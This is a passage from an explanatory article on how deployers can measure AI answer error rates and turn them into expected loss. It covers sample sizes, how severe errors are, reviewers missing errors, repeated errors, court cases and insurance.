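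Comparing two systems usually takes more answers. If p₁ and p₂ are the true error rates, the number of answers needed from each system is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so two equally accurate systems would appear to differ in only one test in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test would detect a real difference of the expected size four times in five.

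For a fall from 4% to 2%, the two products in the square brackets are 0.0384 and 0.0196, which add up to 0.058. Dividing by 0.02² gives 145, and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 1,140 answers per system.

| Old rate → new rate | Relative reduction | Answers needed per system |
|---|---|---|
| 20% → 10% | 50% | About 200 |
| 10% → 5% | 50% | About 430 |
| 4% → 2% | 50% | About 1,140 |
| 2% → 1% | 50% | About 2,320 |
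| 4% → 3% | 25% | About 5,300 |

These numbers apply to a single overall comparison. To detect a fall from 4% to 2% separately for each of three types of request, the insurer would need about 1,140 answers of each type from each system.

Testing both systems on the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed. Suppose only the old system errs on 2.5% of prompts, only the new one errs on 0.5%, and both err on another 1.5%. The error rates are still 4% and 2%, but the paired comparison needs only about 590 prompts. If the two systems' errors were unrelated, pairing would barely reduce the number needed.

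Answers from the same conversation add less information than answers from different conversations, because one mistake often leads to another. If the deployer grades three answers per conversation and the correlation between their errors is 0.3, it needs 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6 times as many answers, or about 1,820 instead of 1,140. Grading only one answer per conversation avoids this increase.

Expert grading at this scale is slow. When Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students check the claims in 10 answers about research papers, the work took about 10 hours, because the students had to understand the papers first. At an hour per answer, grading 1,140 answers from each of two systems would take one person more than a year of full-time work. Answers to questions about opening hours would be far quicker to check.

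### What a small deployer can do

A small deployer can test whether the new system is accurate enough instead of measuring how much it has improved. If it can accept an error rate of 1%, it needs to check 300 random answers from the new system alone. Finding no errors would show that the system is accurate enough, but finding one or two would be inconclusive.

If the deployer wants to compare the old and new systems, it can concentrate on the type of request that causes the most errors. Detecting a fall in the error rate from 20% to 10% takes only about 200 answers per system. The deployer should choose the type by subject, not by picking individual prompts that the old system got wrong. The result will apply only to that type of request.

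For short answers, experts can skip the prompts where both systems gave the same answer, because those answers are either both right or both wrong. If the systems agree on 500 of 600 prompts, the experts have to grade 200 answers instead of 1,200. Grading only the differing answers gives the change in error rate in percentage points, but not the relative reduction, which also depends on how many errors the systems share. The deployer can estimate that number by grading a random sample of the matching answers.

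A grader model can check the rest of a large sample if people first measure how often it is wrong on answers from each system. Similar organisations can also share the work. Each broadcaster in the EBU study reviewed about 140 answers on average, too few for a precise comparison on its own. Small law firms or local councils could pool their reviews in the same way if they used the same grading rules and their users asked similar questions.

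To watch for unannounced changes, the deployer could grade 50 new, randomly chosen answers each week. If the error rate is normally 2%, each sample would contain one error on average, and the deployer could investigate whenever it found four or more. That would give a false alarm about once a year. If the rate jumped to 10%, the check would catch it within a week about 75% of the time, but a rise from 2% to 3% could easily go unnoticed for months.

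## How to turn error frequency into expected loss

An error rate counts every error equally, but one error may cost a deployer nothing and another may lead to a lawsuit. To judge what a reduction is worth, the deployer can estimate its expected loss, the amount that errors would cost it on average:

expected loss = number of answers × Σ (frequency × chance of going uncaught × cost).

The sum is over the kinds of error. For each kind, frequency is the number of errors per answer, and cost is the average cost of an error that nobody catches in time.

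Suppose a deployer tests two systems on 1,000 answers each. Nobody checks the answers before customers read them, so every error goes uncaught. A minor error costs $1 and a severe one $10,000. (All these figures are invented.)

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 39 | 18 |
| Severe errors | 1 | 2 |
| All errors | 40 | 20 |
| Loss from minor errors | $39 | $18 |
| Loss from severe errors | $10,000 | $20,000 |
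| Expected loss | $10,039 | $20,018 |

System B makes half as many errors but costs the deployer twice as much. If a minor error costs $1, B is more expensive whenever a severe error costs more than $21, so the deployer doesn't need to know the exact cost of a severe error to tell which system is more expensive.

Total loss also depends on volume, and people may use a system more once it becomes more accurate. A system that answers 10,000 questions a month with a 4% error rate makes 400 errors. If the error rate halves and use triples, it makes 600 errors in 30,000 answers. If the other terms stay the same, the expected loss per answer halves, and the extra 20,000 answers presumably help some people, but the total loss rises by 50% for whoever bears it.

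### How severe the errors are

Clinical studies show that a single error rate can cover very different kinds of error. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a test of a system that records patients' medication histories, 46 of 2,160 data points were wrong, or about 2%. Nine were wrong dates of birth. In another case, the system recorded a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies, and in several it replaced one combination drug with another.

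In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) graded errors by their possible consequences. They had GPT-4 turn transcripts of primary care consultations into 450 clinical notes. Two doctors checked each sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. An error was "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The doctors also looked for omissions, which were relevant statements in the transcript that were missing from the note.

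| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) | 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm than omissions. This holds per error, but omissions were so common that they made up 77% of the major errors. A hospital can lose just as much from an omission as from a factual error, so the expected-loss sum should include omissions as another kind of error, even though they put no false claim in the note.

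*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) also found mostly omissions in a larger test. It tested 20 language models and four clinical tools with retrieval on real questions that doctors had sent to specialists. Specialists rated the benefit and harm of 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained a potentially severe error, and more than 80% of these errors were omissions.

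A model that makes few harmful statements can therefore still do harm by leaving things out. *IatroBench* (2026) scores harm from statements and harm from omissions separately. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.09 for harm from what it wrote, far below Mistral Large's 0.61, but 1.13 for harm from omissions, above Mistral Large's 0.86. The AI judge that gave these scores was a version of Claude Opus, which was also one of the models tested, so they are weaker evidence than the doctors' ratings. Fine-tuning and filtering can both lower the error rate by shortening answers, but if the lost text included a warning about a drug, the expected loss may have risen.

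Other studies found less danger. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* covers 100 hospital visits and reports that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average. But a low average can include a few very harmful errors, just as losses ranging from $1 to $10,000 can have a low average if most are small.

All these ratings measure what could happen to a patient, and researchers seldom check what actually happened. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review in which only one of 30 studies of medical summaries analysed the risk to patients.

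The formula also requires a numerical loss for each severity level. Asgari and colleagues' scale has five levels, and an outcome usually moves up a level when it affects more than one patient. The death of one patient is "major" and the deaths of several are "catastrophic". The scale ranks outcomes but doesn't set how many minor errors are as bad as one major error. Wu and colleagues give more weight to more severe errors, and the choice of weights can change which system looks safer. If a severe error counts as 10 minor ones, system A scores 49 and system B scores 38, so B looks safer. If it counts as 100, A scores 139 and B scores 218, so A looks safer.

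*No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes using a group of language models to grade medical answers for several kinds of harm, which is cheaper than using expert graders. A deployer would have to compare the models' grades with human grades, separately for severe errors, because a grader that spots minor mistakes well may still miss rare, dangerous ones.

### Whether anyone catches the error

Many deployers rely on staff to check a model's output. How much this reduces the loss depends on how many errors the staff miss, and in experiments they often miss most of them.

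Biro and colleagues (2025) tested this with replies to patients' messages. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians received 18 messages with AI-written draft replies, and four of the drafts contained errors. The medical reference service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately, and that they sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited. The first figure implies that the chance of an error going uncaught was roughly 65–75%. Three quarters of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

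Experience reduces automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it, but does not eliminate it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

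*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that the bias grows when an output is harder to check. It also reports that explanations don't consistently reduce the bias and sometimes make people trust wrong advice more. A deployer shouldn't assume that adding reasons or links to an answer will help its staff catch more errors.

Reviewers do much better in some settings. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut the share of speech-recognition notes with a clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those reviewers were checking transcriptions, which may be easier than questioning a plausible medical judgement. Some evidence also suggests that doctors don't simply copy a chatbot. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, a classifier could barely distinguish notes by doctors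 who had received the chatbot's report from notes by doctors who hadn't. But the trial didn't give doctors deliberately wrong reports, so it doesn't measure how many errors they would catch.

Changing the model can also change the share of errors that reviewers miss. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, RLHF raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted from 41% to 65%. After such a rise, the number of errors would have to fall by 37% to keep the number of uncaught errors the same.

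Reviewers might also become less careful as errors become rarer. Wu and colleagues warn that high accuracy can make people more likely to accept the remaining errors. If a model's errors fell from 40 to 20 per 1,000 answers while the share that reviewers missed rose from 40% to 80%, the number getting through would stay at 16. The experiments above don't show whether this happens, because 30% of the later suggestions in the mammogram study and 22% of the draft replies had errors, far more than a good model would make. A deployer therefore can't rely on those miss rates, or assume that its reviewers will keep catching the same share of errors after an upgrade.

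Reviewers can reject good advice as well as accept bad advice. In a randomised study of 101 physicians by Wu and colleagues, AI assistance improved treatment plans. However, the physicians often left out useful recommendations the AI had made, and their plans still scored lower than those of many AI systems working alone.

The deployer should also add the cost of review to the expected loss. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations, which found that AI drafts often missed clinical context and could add editing work.

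Suppose checking an answer costs $2 and catches half of the severe errors, which cost $10,000 each. If one answer in 1,000 contains a severe error, checking 1,000 answers costs $2,000 and saves $5,000. If a better model makes one severe error in 10,000 answers, checking 1,000 answers still costs $2,000 but saves only $500, so the deployer would save money by no longer checking. The better model would make 90% fewer severe errors, but because none would be caught, the loss from them would fall by only 80%, from $5,000 to $1,000 per 1,000 answers.

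### Repeated and shared errors

A benchmark usually includes each question once, but customers ask some questions thousands of times. Suppose 2,000 of a shop's 10,000 monthly questions are about its refund deadline, and its chatbot always gives the wrong date. On a test of 1,000 different questions, this counts as one error, or 0.1%, but it affects 20% of the answers customers receive. A random sample of real traffic would quickly show the problem.

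Repetition makes an error easier to find and fix. If each customer has a 1% chance of noticing the wrong date and complaining, there is a 95% chance that someone will have complained by the time 300 have asked. One correction then fixes the answer for everyone, but the shop may already owe refunds to hundreds of people.

A complaint doesn't always stop a system from repeating an error. In LG München I (2026), a case against Google, two German publishers said that AI Overviews, the generated summaries above Google's search results, had linked them to subscription scams. By their account, the accusations appeared on 20 January 2026 and again, in different words, on 26 January. Their lawyers complained on 2 February, but a search on 10 February still produced a similar text. Later summaries warned readers not to confuse one of the companies with a dubious business mentioned in similar contexts.

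Different models can also share errors, which limits what a deployer gains from using a second model as a checker. Suppose two models each get 5% of questions wrong. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on only 0.25% of questions. If the second model repeats 40% of the first one's errors, both are wrong on 2%, eight times as many. (These figures are invented, and a deployer would have to measure the overlap on its own questions.)

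### What errors have cost

Published cases give some idea of the sums involved. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling, and he relied on that answer. The airline denied liability, but British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered it to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees. If 10,000 customers had received the same answer and had the same claim, the airline would have owed about C$8 million.

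Lawyers have paid much more for invented citations. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that two attorneys had to pay more than $110,000 after submitting briefs with 15 nonexistent cases and eight made-up quotations. The article also reports that a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases with AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. The count could have risen eightfold without models becoming less accurate, because more lawyers may be using them and more judges and opponents may be checking citations. The tracker also omits fabrications that nobody noticed.

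Consultants have lost money and reputation in a similar way. Voss reports that Deloitte Australia partially refunded the price of a government review, about AU$440,000, because the review contained fabricated academic citations and an invented quote. 張 (2026), in *AI幻覺問題真的解決了嗎*, gives the refund as the full AU$440,000, so the exact loss is uncertain. 張 also reports that KPMG withdrew a study of AI agents after the software company GPTZero found that only 5 of the study's 45 citations pointed correctly to a source. The cost of that withdrawal is harder to estimate in dollars.

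The Munich case concerned harm to companies that hadn't used the system. On 28 May 2026 the court prohibited Google from repeating most of the disputed claims about the two publishers, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The fine applies to future violations, so it isn't compensation for the earlier summaries. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) explains that the system had confused the publishers with other companies and made connections that none of its linked sources contained.

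The court treated the summaries as Google's own content, so Google couldn't use the legal protections for search engines that merely display other people's pages. It also rejected the argument that users should check the answers themselves. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* adds that the court wanted victims to have a legal remedy. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) considers the false statement ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual.

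If other courts follow this reasoning, some losses will move from the people harmed by false statements to the companies that publish them. But the ruling is an interim injunction, and The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* reports that Google plans to appeal. A Berlin court reached the opposite conclusion in June, though in a different context.

These cases show that large losses are possible, but a deployer can't average them to estimate what its own errors will cost, because courts and newspapers mostly deal with errors that someone noticed and considered worth pursuing. For common kinds of error, the deployer can make a better estimate from its own refunds, complaints, corrections and legal bills. For rare ones, it can ask its lawyers or insurer for a low and a high estimate and check whether both lead to the same choice of system.

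Anyone estimating expected loss should also decide whose losses to count. An insurer's chatbot might wrongly tell a customer that a policy doesn't cover storm damage. If the customer then doesn't claim for a damaged roof, the insurer saves money and the customer pays for the repair. An estimate based only on the insurer's accounts would count this error as a gain.

### What insurance changes

Some insurance products have begun to cover financial losses from hallucinations, according to 張. Such a policy can protect a deployer from a loss it couldn't survive, but it doesn't make errors less costly overall.

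Suppose a policy covers the severe errors in the first example, with the deployer paying the first $2,000 of each loss as a deductible. System A's deployer then pays $2,039 per 1,000 answers, and system B's pays $4,018. The insurer expects to pay the other $8,000 for A and $16,000 for B, and has to recover those sums and its own expenses through premiums. An insurer that set premiums by error rate alone would charge less for B, even though B's expected claims are larger.

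The wording of the policy can matter more than its price. If it excludes losses from AI-generated text, the deployer pays for all of them, so before launching a chatbot, a company should check its existing liability policies for this exclusion and for how they treat repeated errors. For example, a wrong refund date might cost 2,000 customers $50 each, which the deployer has to reimburse. If this counts as one event under the policy, the insurer pays $98,000 of the $100,000, but if each customer counts as a separate claim, the insurer pays nothing because every claim is below the deductible.

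Shared errors are a problem for the insurer too. Suppose it covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim. Its expected loss is $10 million. If the claims are independent, it will almost never have to pay more than about $20 million. If all the companies use the same model and a single fault would lead them all to claim, there is a 1% chance that it will have to pay $1 billion. The expected loss is the same in both cases, but the second could bankrupt the insurer, which gives it a reason to charge more, limit its cover or exclude such losses.

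### The case for counting errors

Despite these limits, the error rate is useful because other people can repeat the test with the same questions and compare the results across models. Expected loss depends on a company's customers, staff and contracts, so two deployers could correctly calculate very different losses for the same model.

Experts also find it harder to agree on how severe an error is than on whether a statement is true. In Wu and colleagues' study, the experts' ratings of appropriate and inappropriate actions were within two points of each other 95.5% of the time, which is encouraging but allows for some disagreement about how serious an error was. Agreement can also vary by subject. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, two experts rated each note for quality rather than severity, and they agreed closely on every criterion in general medicine but only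 moderately on 6 of 11 criteria in cardiology.

Severe errors are often too rare to count reliably. In the first example, system A made one severe error in 1,000 answers and system B made two, a difference that could easily be chance. By the formula for comparing two error rates, a deployer would need about 23,500 answers from each system to distinguish severe error rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, compared with about 1,140 for overall rates of 4% and 2%. The deployer therefore has good evidence that B makes fewer errors overall, but almost no evidence that B is more dangerous. Before rejecting B, the deployer should gather more evidence on severe errors, perhaps by testing the requests where they are most likely.

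The error rate is also a good guide to the loss when the other terms don't change. If an upgrade halves every kind of error, while reviewers miss the same share of errors and people use the system as much as before, the expected loss halves. A deployer with little information about severity could reasonably start by assuming that the other terms stay the same, especially when the new system is a small update to the old one.

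However, changing the prompt alone can also change the mix of errors. Asgari and colleagues compared their two best prompts on the same 25 consultations. The first led to one major hallucination and 10 major omissions, and the second led to two major hallucinations and no major omissions. Someone who counted only major hallucinations would choose the first prompt, even though it led to 11 major errors in total and the second led to two.

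A low error rate is also no reason to dismiss a complaint from someone harmed by a particular error. After the Munich ruling, Google said the overwhelming majority of AI Overviews were accurate (Foo, 2026, *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules*). That may well be true, and it matters to someone deciding whether to trust the next summary, but the publishers' loss depended on what the summaries said about them and how many people read it.

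Finally, the deployer should compare the expected loss with that of the realistic alternative. In a hospital, that alternative is seldom doing nothing, which in Wu and colleagues' test would have carried a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than even the worst AI system. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that notes written by people contain one error and four omissions on average. A hospital should therefore have its graders assess its doctors' notes in the same way as the model's.

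### What to record beside the rate

A deployer can collect most of what it needs while it tests the system and handles complaints.

| What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Number of answers, by type of request | Shows whether total errors rose because use grew |
| Severity of each error, under written definitions | Gives a separate frequency for each kind of error |
| Important omissions and declined questions | Shows whether false claims fell because the system says less |
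| Who caught the error, and at what stage | Gives the chance of going uncaught |
| Time spent on review | Gives the cost of checking |
| Number of people who received the same false answer | Shows which errors repeat |
| Cost of each uncaught error, and who paid it | Gives the average cost for each kind of error |

Errors that nobody catches won't appear in the complaints, so the deployer has to measure how often reviewers miss errors. It can add known errors to a sample of the drafts that reviewers check and count how many they miss, as Biro and colleagues did. If reviewers miss 20 of 50 planted errors, the miss rate is 40%, with a 95% interval from about 26% to 54%. The planted errors should resemble the model's real ones in kind and frequency, since reviewers might look harder if every fourth draft were wrong. The deployer also has to remove any planted errors that reviewers miss before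 the drafts reach customers.

For each severe error, the deployer should keep the full request, the answer, and the version of the system that gave it. It can then run the same request several times on a new system to see whether the error returns. This shows whether the upgrade fixed the errors that caused the deployer's largest losses, but it doesn't measure the new system's overall error rate.
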